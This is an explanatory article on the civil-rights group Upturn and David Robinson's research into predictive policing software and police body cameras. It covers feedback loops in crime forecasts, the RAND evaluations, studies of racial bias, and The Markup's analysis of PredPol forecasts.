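# David Robinson and Upturn's reports on predictive policing and police body cameras

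## Upturn, David Robinson and the police technology they studied

Upturn is a nonprofit research and advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on how technology affects civil rights in the United States. Between 2014 and 2018 it published some of the first civil-rights studies of predictive policing and body-worn cameras, two tools that American police were then adopting. Predictive policing uses statistical analysis to pick out places or people for police attention before a crime occurs. Body-worn cameras are video cameras that officers wear on the uniform, hat or glasses. David Robinson, one of Upturn's two founders, led the group for most of that time and was the lead author of its main report on forecasting software, *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016). According to Upturn's summary, the report found that at least 20 of the country's 50 largest police forces had used such a system.

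### A consulting firm for civil-rights groups

Robinson, a lawyer by training, and Harlan Yu, a computer scientist, started Upturn in 2011 under the name Robinson + Yu. According to InfluenceWatch, a site where the conservative Capital Research Center profiles advocacy groups, the name changed in 2015. Upturn says it began as a consulting firm that advised nonprofits and foundations on civil rights, surveillance, consumer privacy, voting and government transparency, and became a nonprofit in 2017. Its early police work, including the 2016 report, therefore came from a small private company with philanthropic clients.

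Public grant records show what those clients wanted. In July 2013 the Ford Foundation approved $338,000 for a year's work. Part of it was to help the Civil Rights Roundtable, a forum of civil-rights organizations, engage on privacy and data. The rest paid for research on big data and financial access and for advice on online voter registration. A second Ford grant in September 2014, for $480,000, paid for "technology and policy support" for the forum's members. Funding for general running costs came later. The MacArthur Foundation's *Upturn* page lists $750,000 over three years from 2017. In August 2018 the Ford Foundation approved $2.3 million, which it raised to $3.05 million the following May.

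Civil-rights organizations had members, lawyers and standing in Congress, but few people who could read a software vendor's contract or explain what a scoring model did with its inputs. Upturn supplied those people. In *Promoting equity and justice in digital technology*, Ahmed credits Upturn with getting major online platforms to ban advertisements for predatory payday loans, and describes partnerships with civil-rights and public-interest groups as the basis of all its work. Ahmed was writing for Luminate, a philanthropic funder that had given Upturn a grant in 2016 and then $750,000 in core support, so the praise deserves some skepticism. However, the description of Upturn's method matches what the other funders wrote.

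Upturn never presented itself as a neutral auditor of police technology. Its early grants were meant to equip one side of the debate, which is a reason to examine its arguments more closely. That concern applies less to its counts, because Upturn worked largely from public documents and anyone could repeat them.

### Who wrote what

Robinson led Upturn until about 2018. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *David G. Robinson*, he then spent three years as a visiting scientist at Cornell University, where he developed *Voices in the Code*, a book about the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States, before teaching at Apple University, Apple's in-house school. He later joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and led transparency work on its safety team until he quit in the fall of 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style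 safeguards* (2026).

Robinson is credited on only some of Upturn's police work. He wrote *Stuck in a Pattern* with Logan Koepke, an analyst at Upturn. Upturn and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organizations, jointly published a scorecard that rated police departments' body camera policies, and Yu was Upturn's spokesman on it. Yu and Miranda Bogen wrote the companion paper, *The Illusion of Accuracy* (2017), which argues that officers should write a first report before they watch their footage.

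| Work | Year | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* | 2014 | David Robinson, Harlan Yu, Aaron Rieke |
| The body-camera scorecard | 2015, 2016, 2017 | The Leadership Conference and Upturn, as organizations |
| *Stuck in a Pattern* | 2016 | David Robinson, Logan Koepke |
| *The Illusion of Accuracy* | 2017 | Harlan Yu, Miranda Bogen |
| *Danger Ahead* | 2018 | Logan Koepke, David Robinson |

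Robinson was running Upturn when the scorecards came out, and presumably he agreed with them. But the Leadership Conference helped set the criteria, and Yu and Bogen made the detailed case about footage and memory. Robinson makes his own argument in the work on prediction, in policing and later in the courts.

### From big data to forecasting crime

That argument starts with *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, which the firm published in September 2014. Earlier that year, the Leadership Conference and a group of allied organizations had signed a short statement of civil-rights principles for "the era of big data," calling among other things for an end to high-tech profiling and for fairness in automated decisions. Robinson, Yu and Rieke illustrated these general principles with cases from finance, hiring, criminal justice and the government's own collection of data. They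 typically took one system and examined who was harmed by its rules or mistakes. Car insurers had begun to offer discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. If the insurer treats late-night trips as risky, people who work night shifts pay more, and low-income and minority workers are more likely to work those shifts. E-Verify, the federal system employers use to check that a new hire may legally work, wrongly flagged lawful immigrants far more often than native-born citizens. Both systems can produce a racial gap without using data on race. The chapter on policing described the spread of forecasting from neighborhoods to individuals, with Chicago as its example. The report relied on published evidence and included no original tests, so it identifies where harm could arise but doesn't measure how much had occurred.

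Upturn needed a definition of predictive policing for its later work on police forecasting, and there was no standard one. *Predictive Policing Systems*, its inventory of the products on the market, borrowed from a 2013 report that RAND, a policy research institute, wrote with sponsorship from the Justice Department's research arm. RAND defined predictive policing as using analytical techniques, mainly quantitative ones, to find "likely targets for police intervention" and to "prevent crime or solve past crimes by making statistical predictions." This definition is broad enough to include a detective using software to match a suspect to last year's burglaries, a use that has hardly figured in the public debate.

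RAND also sorted the methods by whether they predict crimes, future offenders, the perpetrators of past crimes, or victims. Upturn repeated this list in its inventory but left out future offenders, an odd omission given how much controversy that category has caused. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish place-based systems, which forecast where and when crime is likely, from person-based systems, which score individuals on their risk of committing or suffering violence.

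PredPol, a company that grew out of academic research in California, sold the best-known place-based system. The software divides a city into squares about 500 feet on a side and scores each one using the type, location and time of recorded crimes. In the model that PredPol's founders published, the score combines a background rate with a temporary increase after each new crime. The background rate reflects how much crime police have recorded in the square over the long run. The increase fades over days, and it reflects a real pattern, since burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. Patrol officers receive the highest-scoring squares at the start of a shift. The calculation doesn't refer to any named person, but Upturn's criticism would begin with its complete dependence on what police have recorded.

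Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which police and reporters also called the "heat list," is the standard example of a person-based system. The department began with a few hundred names in 2013 and later scored a far larger population, estimating each person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. When the city released the data, Upturn counted almost 400,000 people on the list, equal to about one in seven of Chicago's population. Almost 290,000 of them had scores that, by the department's account, would bring more scrutiny. Age affected a person's score most. The usual argument for such tools is that a very small number of people are involved in most of the violence and that police should concentrate on them, which is hard to reconcile with a list this large.

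Most of the systems that Upturn found in use forecast where crime would happen, though person-based scoring drew much of the public interest. PredPol and the Chicago list both had roots in university research. Private companies built most of the others, with little visible input from academics. Large technology firms were also entering the market. IBM and Microsoft had adapted existing data-analysis products for police, and Motorola had bought a smaller company with a forecasting product.

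*Danger Ahead*, a 2018 article by Koepke and Robinson in the *Washington Law Review*, applies the problem of old records to pretrial risk assessments, statistical tools that estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. Many states were adopting these tools as part of bail reform, in the hope of jailing fewer people. Koepke and Robinson argued that developers build the tools from records of people released under the old rules, but reform then changes what happens after release. For example, courts start sending text-message reminders of hearing dates, and more defendants turn up. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people with a certain profile used to miss court, and that with reminders only 15 do (these numbers are invented). The tool would still estimate their risk at 20 percent. Koepke and Robinson called such estimates "zombie predictions,"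 and Upturn warned on its website of tools that "will blindly predict such risks remain as high as ever." The problem is smaller if reform lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the tool still ranks people correctly and a court can re-estimate the percentages from new data. But many courts attach recommendations to fixed scores, so the level of risk matters as well as the ranking. New data also arrive slowly and are incomplete, because people who stay in jail leave no record of whether they would have come back to court. Koepke and Robinson also argued that the cutoffs that turn a score into "release" or "detain" are moral choices that deserve public debate, and that a scientific-looking number could make it easier to jail people for vaguely defined "dangerousness." Their central claim, that a forecast goes wrong when conditions have changed since its data were collected,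 would hold even if the old records were perfectly accurate and unbiased.

### Cameras after Ferguson

Body cameras spread for different reasons, and much more publicly. On August 9, 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old. No police camera recorded it. Witnesses disagreed about whether Brown had his hands up or was moving toward the officer, and weeks of protest followed. By the end of the month, Ferguson's officers were wearing donated cameras. In November, when a grand jury declined to indict the officer, Brown's family asked the public to join a campaign to put a camera on every officer on the street. A week later, President Obama proposed spending $75 million over three years to help departments buy 50,000 cameras. In September 2015, the Justice Department awarded a first round of more than $23 million to agencies in 32 states.

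Earlier shootings had led to protests but not to much new equipment. Cameras were unusual because nearly everyone wanted them. Families and civil-rights groups expected evidence against officers who lied, police chiefs expected evidence against people who made false complaints, and mayors had something they could buy quickly. Supporters could also cite a striking study from Rialto, California, where the police chief and researchers at Cambridge University randomly assigned cameras to shifts in 2012 and 2013. Officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras, and complaints against the department fell by nearly 90 percent from the year before. But Rialto had only 54 frontline officers, and the study measured the fall in complaints against the previous year, not between shifts with and without cameras. This was weak evidence for a national program, but there was little other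 evidence in late 2014.

The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about a third of local police departments used body cameras in some form in 2013. By 2016, it found, 47 percent of general-purpose agencies, a category that also includes sheriffs' offices, had acquired them, as had about 80 percent of the largest departments. Departments were buying cameras faster than they were settling rules on when an officer must record, who may see the video, and how long the department keeps it. The Leadership Conference and Upturn set out to grade those written rules.

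Upturn could collect and compare departments' body camera policies because cameras are hard to hide. Upturn's staff pointed out that the public can see a camera, every officer needs training and a written procedure to use one, and the footage appears in court and on the news. Forecasting software may be just a program on a crime analyst's computer in a central office. It can change where patrols go without the public noticing, and sometimes without the patrol officers knowing. A department can also try two systems at once or quietly drop one. To study the software, Upturn first had to find out which departments had it and what data went into it. Vendors often kept both secret and required their police customers to do the same.

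## "Stuck in a Pattern": what the 2016 report found and argued

Robinson and Koepke worked mainly from the public record. They took the country's 50 largest police departments, added a few others that had considered forecasting software, and looked for evidence that each had used it or was considering it. Upturn published the report on August 31, 2016. The same day, 17 advocacy groups issued a joint statement, which Upturn had helped draft, warning that the tools threatened civil rights.

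### What the public record showed

In his summary of the report for Upturn, Robinson counts at least 20 departments that had used a predictive policing system and at least 11 more that were looking into one. Both numbers are minimums, because a department missing from the count may have left no paper trail. The first number also covers any department that tried a system and gave it up. The count is therefore a good guide to how far the idea had spread among big-city police, but it doesn't show how many were running forecasts in the summer of 2016.

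Only a few of these cities had held a meaningful public debate about the software. Chicago was the only place where Robinson and Koepke found any policy on how police could use it.

Upturn also identified ten companies selling predictive policing tools, according to StateScoop's *As ‘predictive policing’ data tools spread nationwide*. Most of the products relied on historical crime data, and some added geographic data or social media posts. For the companion inventory of these products, Upturn went through marketing material, webinars, the police trade press, research papers, news reports, public contracts, and documents released under freedom-of-information laws. The staff wanted to know what each system predicts, what data it uses, what approach it takes, how it analyzes the data, how accurate it is, which departments have it, and what they do with the forecasts.

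"Stuck in a Pattern" found that many vendors said their forecasts came from a department's historical crime data, but almost none specified whether that meant arrests, calls from the public, or both. Few listed the crimes they forecast, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether drug offenses were included. Vendors routinely called their methods trade secrets and withheld them even from the police departments paying for the systems.

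Claims about accuracy were especially hard to check. One vendor advertised that its product predicted "more than twice as much crime" in every city it had examined, but Upturn found no mention of the baseline. Doubling the success rate of an experienced analyst with a map of last month's burglaries would be impressive, but it is easy to beat map squares picked at random. Even a ratio with a clear baseline can mislead when the event is rare. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, imagine a method that finds 6 future killers in a group of 100,000 people where the old method found 1. This is a 500 percent improvement, but police would still have to intervene with all 100,000 people to reach those 6.

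### How a forecast can confirm itself

"Stuck in a Pattern" mainly argues that predictive policing software forecasts which crimes police will detect, because it learns from police records. Those records depend on what residents choose to report, where commanders send patrols, and what officers do when they get there. Criminologists have warned for decades that they are a poor measure of how much crime occurs. If a department reads the software's output as a forecast of crime itself, it sends officers back to the places they already watched most closely.

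Robinson writes that he read everything he could find on how police used the tools, and consistently found that they did more enforcement in the areas the computer flagged and didn't adopt different or more humane tactics. The extra citations and arrests then enter the records used to make the next forecast. The report, as quoted by StateScoop, called this "a cycle of self-fulfilling prophecies."

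Robinson and Koepke argue that police records become distorted even when police have a good reason to concentrate on a neighborhood, such as a run of shootings. If officers have spent more time in minority neighborhoods, the forecasts will repeat that racial pattern. Robinson adds that people tend to overestimate the objectivity of computer output, so the distortion becomes harder to challenge once it appears as a score on a map.

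An example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Two areas, A and B, each have 100 crimes a month that only a patrol can find, such as drug possession. The percentage of an area's crimes that police find equals the percentage of patrols they send there. For historical reasons, A gets 60 percent of the patrols and B gets 40 percent. Officers record 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, the software recommends a 60/40 split, and the same thing happens the next month. The records continue to show more crime in A, although both areas have the same amount. If the department instead sends every patrol to whichever area ranks higher, officers record 100 crimes in A and none in B.

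If victims also report 50 crimes in each area, regardless of where the patrols are, the records show 110 crimes in A and 90 in B, so the split moves to 55/45. A month later it is 52.5/47.5, and the gap keeps halving toward zero. But even with these reports, the department that sends everyone to the top-ranked area records 150 crimes in A and 50 in B, so A stays on top.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) turned the argument into a proof. It models one officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the color of a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes. The ball goes back into the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color is added, which makes a return visit more likely.

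If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of visits to A eventually settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many red and black balls were in the urn at the start. The split in visits therefore depends on old records and early luck, and further visits don't correct it to reflect the equal crime rates.

The result is more extreme when the rates differ. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up going to B essentially all the time. The odds that a new ball is A's rather than B's are the number of A balls times 0.10 to the number of B balls times 0.11. B's chance of getting each new ball is therefore slightly higher than its current share of the balls, so its share tends to keep growing. B really does have more crime, and the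 starting balls stop mattering in the long run. The harm is that patrols exaggerate a small difference, which is a somewhat different problem from the inherited bias that Upturn stressed.

The researchers also ran the model on data from Oakland, California, using police records as the starting balls and estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on the drug-use estimates, the top area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols split between them. When the data included only crimes that patrols found, the simulation sent it 100 percent.

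How much reports from residents help depends on how different the areas are. If the two kinds of record count equally, and both match true crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives these results for area A:

| Crime rate in A and B | A's correct share of patrols | A's share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 20% | 33.3% | 26.8% |

The error in the top row is too small to matter much. The error in the bottom row would leave area A with about a fifth fewer patrols than it should get. So the loop is a serious problem for some systems and a minor one for others, depending on the data they use. A National Academies publication describes an early place-based tool that used calls for service and incident reports but not arrests, which should weaken the loop considerably. This is why it mattered that vendors wouldn't specify their data.

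Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair that doesn't require access to the software's code. The department would discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and a larger share where it patrols more. In the invented example, it would drop 60 percent of the 60 crimes found in A and 40 percent of the 40 found in B, which correctly leaves 24 in each.

However, the repair depends on recorded crime tracking actual crime when patrols are even, and victims in some neighborhoods are less willing to call the police. Suppose that A and B have the same number of victims, but victims report 50 crimes in A and only 30 in B. The patrol split in the example then drifts to 62.5/37.5, the same ratio as 50 to 30, even if patrols start out equal. Discarding patrol records can't remove this bias, because it comes from victims' calls. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when reporting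 differs by area. In this case, the neighborhood where people trust the police least gets too few patrols, so the bias can produce neglect as well as overpolicing.

### The two RAND evaluations

Robinson and Koepke knew of two rigorous American studies by researchers with no stake in the tool they tested. Both came from RAND, and neither found a safety benefit. The same three researchers wrote both under a single Justice Department grant, so the studies are not independent of each other.

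In Chicago, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which had 426 names and went to district commanders in March 2013. The model identified people whom police had arrested together with someone who later became a homicide victim, or who were one step further removed from a victim. Because the department wouldn't assign people to the list at random, the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 other people with such links, weighted to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrest history and risk score. They followed both groups for a year.

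Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and 3 of the victims were on the list. Listed people were about as likely to be shot or killed as the matched comparison group. Citywide homicides were lower after the list came out, but the researchers found a similar drop when they pretended it had come out several months earlier, so they attributed the drop to an existing trend. Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this ratio is based on 9 arrests among them and 5 in the comparison group. The police department explained that officers consulted the list when looking for suspects.

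Robinson quotes RAND's conclusion that the effort "does not appear to have been successful in reducing gun violence." He leaves out the rest of the sentence, where RAND adds that the pilot "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators." With so few arrests this was speculation, and a civil-rights lawyer might reply that a list of likely victims had turned into a list of suspects. But the summary should still have mentioned the possible benefit.

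It is also hard to know whether the forecast failed or the police response did. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's crime-strategy meetings, and the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of them. Most districts just told officers to make contact with the people on it. Listed people were 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded contact with an officer, but their overall chance of arrest was not significantly higher. This supports only part of Robinson's claim that police respond to forecasts with more citations and arrests. By the time the study came out, the department was using a fourth version of the model. Its developers said 29 percent of the top 400 people on the newer list were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

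The Shreveport study was a randomized experiment. In 2012 the city's police built their own model, which estimated the chance of a property crime in the coming month in each 400-by-400-foot cell of a grid. Three districts received maps of the high-risk cells, while three similar districts used conventional maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups paid officers overtime to work the places on their maps. Over seven months, compared with the same months of the previous year, property crime fell by about 40 offenses per district in the forecast group and about 24 in the other group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

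But RAND calculated that the experiment was too small to reliably detect a drop in crime of less than about 30 percent. In the first four months, crime in the two forecast districts under one command fell by 35 percent relative to the comparison districts. That command had put in far more hours than the other, but the researchers warned that the drop could be natural variation. Officers' monthly hours on the project fell by more than 60 percent between the start and the end, and the planning meetings meant to keep the districts' tactics consistent never took place.

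The comparison group in Shreveport also sent extra officers to high-crime blocks, so the experiment can't show whether that tactic works. It tested whether a forecast is a better guide than an ordinary crime map. Some officers doubted that it was, remarking when new maps arrived that they already knew where the hot spots were.

StateScoop quotes the report as stating that independent research "has yet to find any benefit for community safety." This was accurate in 2016, but neither study was big enough to rule out a moderate benefit. A reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the tools had been shown to fail.

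The report separately reviewed studies by the people who build the tools. Several found a benefit, "unsurprisingly," in Robinson's word. One paper, co-written by developers of forecasting software, reported a field experiment in which the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a professional crime analyst did, and patrols that followed its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. Saunders and colleagues considered that experiment alongside the Shreveport trial and described the evidence as mixed, which seems fairer than counting only the studies without a conflict of interest. A developer's stake in the result is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't make the result wrong. This experiment at least had a clear baseline, unlike the vendor's claim in Upturn's inventory.

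### What Upturn recommended

The report made four recommendations, according to Robinson's summary for Upturn:

- more independent and rigorous validation of the techniques
- more data in the systems that reflects a community's priorities
- more public engagement, local and national, about the risks and benefits
- informed public approval before a department deploys a system.

None of these would have banned predictive policing software. The fourth would have changed practice the most, because few cities had debated the software before their police started using it.

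Robinson and Koepke argued that most departments judged themselves on only some of what matters in policing. They recommended that police record every use of coercive authority and survey crime victims about the officers they dealt with. A department with those figures could reward a commander who reduced burglaries with fewer stops, instead of one who simply made more arrests. In Upturn's *Predictive policing isn't about the future*, Koepke similarly urged police to rely less on enforcement as a measure of success.

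Robinson's favorite example was the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police department in North Carolina, which used forecasting on its own officers. Working with University of Chicago researchers, the department estimated which officers were most likely to have an "adverse interaction" with a member of the public over the next two years, and offered them counseling. StateScoop reports that the model did better than the department's existing warning system and that negative encounters fell, but gives no figures for either.

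Robinson thought the important difference was what happens when the forecast is wrong. Someone who gets an unnecessary offer of counseling or mental health care loses little, while a mistaken arrest can seriously disrupt a person's life. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about the Chicago list, that false alarms matter much less when the response is cheap and harmless. A model of officer misconduct still has a version of the data problem, because it can learn only from recorded incidents, and residents who distrust the police may not complain. Robinson also doubted that many departments would follow Charlotte-Mecklenburg, telling reporters that "the odds look pretty long."

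## How the predictive policing report was received and how its claims have fared

The 17 groups behind the joint statement that accompanied "Stuck in a Pattern" included the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Although Upturn helped draft it, the statement's language is much harsher than the report's. In the copy on the ACLU's website, *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), the groups call American policing "profoundly flawed" and warn that forecasting software gives it a "misleading and undeserved imprimatur of impartiality." They made six points:

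- Vendors and police keep the systems secret. Some vendors even ask departments to accept gag clauses or to spend officers' time resisting public records requests.
- The systems aim only at the reported crime rate and ignore other goals, such as community trust and less use of force.
- A computer's hunch can't justify a stop, search or arrest, because the Fourth Amendment requires specific reasons to suspect a person.
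- Police use forecasts mainly to step up enforcement, when the same information could direct job training or health services.
- Most departments haven't used prediction to find officers who are at risk of misconduct.
- Departments don't monitor the systems' effects by race and neighborhood.

The groups wanted independent experts to test each system before wide deployment, and they wanted public audits for as long as police used it. These requests were close to Robinson and Koepke's recommendations and did not include a ban. The groups also agreed that data could improve policing, but their statement mentioned better uses of data briefly, while Robinson and Koepke presented them as a practical option for police chiefs. The groups wrote in the same statement that systems "engineered to support the status quo have no place in American policing." They also described the data behind the forecasts,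 including patterns of 911 calls, as "profoundly limited and biased." That criticism goes further than the feedback argument, which applies mainly to crimes that patrols find.

The Leadership Conference's press release, *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016), quoted the group's president, Wade Henderson, condemning "fortune-teller policing." The Hill's *Civil rights, tech groups sound the alarm about ‘predictive policing’* focused on the groups' fears of racial bias and mentioned Upturn's report in only one sentence. In November, a Washington Post headline asked whether the software was a "holy grail" or biased against minorities. Upturn's more detailed points about baselines and types of data didn't fit easily into that debate.

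### How police, vendors and scholars answered

Police who liked the software pointed to falling crime. The department in Reading, Pennsylvania, which adopted PredPol in 2013, credited it with a 23 percent drop in burglaries. That is weak evidence, because burglary was falling across the country in those years. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) describes a pilot in Atlanta, where crime fell by 8 and 9 percent in two zones with PredPol and rose in the zones without it. This is better evidence because it includes a comparison, but the zones were not assigned at random.

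PredPol responded to civil rights concerns mainly by saying that its software uses no data on race. The company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems, according to The Markup, a nonprofit news site that later investigated it. This argument is unconvincing in a segregated city, where location is a strong clue to residents' race. PredPol's better defense was that it told departments to forecast crimes with clear victims and to leave out drug offenses and others that depend on officers' discretion. If departments followed that advice, much of the feedback problem would go away.

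Legal scholars found the report useful as a survey. Ferguson (2017), in *Policing Predictive Policing*, cited it as evidence of how widely forecasting had spread, and set out nine issues that police should settle before they adopt any such tool, from data quality to system security. He also noted that researchers had studied the forecasting of burglaries and car thefts fairly rigorously, but police extended the method to shootings and then to individuals without comparable research.

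Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, extended the criticism of police records. They looked at 13 jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting tools while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to the forecasting system. This problem differs from uneven patrols because some of these records could describe crimes that never happened, such as drug possession where an officer had planted the drugs. Retired commanders in New York also described pressure to keep serious crimes out of the statistics, which would make a neighborhood look safer than it was. Richardson and colleagues showed that bad data was available to these systems, but in most cases secrecy prevented them from finding out whether it had changed a forecast.

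### Testing the claim of racial bias

The best-known test of the feedback argument, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), came out the same year as Upturn's report. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. By combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, they estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly nonwhite, low-income neighborhoods as in the rest of the city.

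Lum and Isaac then used the algorithm to choose squares for extra patrols on each day of 2011. The patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. To simulate a feedback loop, they increased recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the patrols went. The forecasts for those squares rose further and further above those for other squares.

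The simulation shows what the formula does with biased records, but it involved no actual patrols, and the 20 percent was an assumption. It also used drug crimes, which PredPol told its customers to leave out. Some customers ignored that advice, and The Markup found almost 9,600 PredPol forecasts for drug-related offenses in Piscataway, New Jersey.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used real arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) and cited the 17 groups' statement among the concerns they set out to test. Brantingham and Mohler are two of PredPol's founders. The study's data came from the Los Angeles field experiment that Saunders and colleagues had compared with the Shreveport trial. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time on duty. The researchers randomly assigned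 either the algorithm or a crime analyst to choose each day's boxes, and the officers didn't know which had chosen them.

The racial makeup of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime occurred in those boxes too. The ratio of arrests to reported crimes was about the same under both methods in two divisions, and in the third it was lower with the algorithm (8.5 percent, compared with 14.9 percent).

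This is good evidence that switching from an analyst to this algorithm didn't make arrests much more racially skewed, but it can't show that either method was fair. If the analysts were sending too many officers to Black and Latino neighborhoods and the algorithm did the same, the experiment would find no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches, and only 1.6 percent of the department's contacts with the public end in arrest. The experiment also couldn't detect a feedback loop that built up over months, because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so crimes recorded under one method became part of the history available to the other.

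The experiment also supports the software less strongly than PredPol's supporters often suggest. Crime fell 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts' maps, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better.

The Markup describes a 2018 paper co-written by one of PredPol's founders. It estimated that in Indianapolis, PredPol's method would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents to 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. PredPol didn't adopt it, and its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the change would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. He had a point, because a patrol can be a service as well as a burden, and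 equal patrols would be unfair if one neighborhood had three times as many robberies as another.

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, estimated both the benefit and the burden of predictive policing in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes used in its forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that went to officers with boxes of similar risk that didn't.

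Jabri found about 3 fewer serious property and violent crimes for every 1,000 boxes that officers received, compared with an average of 9.3. That is a reduction of roughly 30 percent, and she found no sign that the crime had moved to the surrounding squares. This is a serious reason to update Upturn's statement that independent research had yet to find any safety benefit. However, Jabri's study is one working paper from one place, and she had no records of where officers went. The study also measures the effect of sending police to risky squares, which a good analyst could identify without the software.

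Jabri found a statistically significant racial gap in arrests for serious violent crimes within the boxes and the squares around them: arrests of white people fell, while arrests of Black people didn't. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, led to more arrests of Black people. There was no significant racial gap for serious property crimes.

Her results also show that Upturn's feedback loop depends on the type of crime. Reports of gunfire went up in the boxes that officers received, perhaps because officers heard the shots themselves or residents were more willing to report them with police nearby. Those reports were among the software's inputs, so they would tend to bring patrols back. Burglaries and robberies went down, which would tend to send later patrols elsewhere.

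### What PredPol predicted in 38 places

Until 2021, outsiders had to work with simulations or data that PredPol or a police department chose to share. Then The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found millions of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. They analyzed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and compared them with census data on "block groups," areas of about 600 to 3,000 people.

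In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the block groups with the most forecasts had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28 of them, the block groups with the fewest forecasts had a higher proportion of white residents. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 people, received 12,187 forecasts in under two years, or about 19 a day.

The pattern is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. For Latino residents alone, it held in 21 of the 38 places, just over half. The correlations between forecasts and race were weak in the typical jurisdiction, at 0.16 for the Black share of the population and –0.26 for the white share. Ten places didn't follow the trend, partly because many forecasts there were for parking lots and main roads in wealthier areas. But a block group is much bigger than a PredPol box, which could hide differences. When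 The Markup looked at single blocks in a small sample of stable areas, the forecasts clustered on the blocks with more Black and Latino residents about two-thirds of the time.

MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete." He said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts by mistake, and that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports made after those departments had stopped using the software. The Markup had already checked when each department used the software and removed forecasts from outside those dates. It kept the Jacksonville forecasts because police there had received them.

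MacDonald's more important objection was that these neighborhoods got more boxes because their residents reported more crimes. The Markup's analysis can't rule this out, because it compares forecasts with who lives in a neighborhood, not with how many people are victimized there. In a later article, The Markup cited federal survey findings that Black, Latino and lower-income victims are more likely than white and higher-income victims to report a crime. If so, forecasts based on victims' reports would somewhat exaggerate crime in poorer and minority neighborhoods, even without bias in patrols. It would also be less likely that distrust of the police leaves those neighborhoods underpatrolled overall, although this may happen in particular places.

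### Accuracy, and whether anyone followed the forecasts

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested the accuracy of the software's forecasts, which the 2021 investigation couldn't do. Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only one of the 38 departments that supplied more than a day of records on where its officers had been. The Markup examined 23,631 of Plainfield's 2018 forecasts, all for places that officers hadn't visited, so patrols couldn't have deterred the predicted crime. A forecast counted as correct if police received a report of that type of crime in the predicted location during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below 0.5 percent, and the rate for burglary was 0.1 percent.

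The low success rate is partly explained by the number of forecasts. Plainfield received about 80 a day, and the most crimes of any type that it recorded in a day was 22, so most forecasts had to be wrong. A low success rate also doesn't mean that a forecast is worse than guessing. In an invented example, a town has 600 squares and one car theft a day. A square picked at random would be right about 0.17 percent of the time, so software with a 0.5 percent success rate would be three times as good as chance and still wrong 199 times out of 200. The Markup didn't compare the software with chance or with an analyst's map, so the Plainfield result is more useful as a measure of what officers experienced. A sergeant who sent a car to every predicted location would almost never find the predicted crime.

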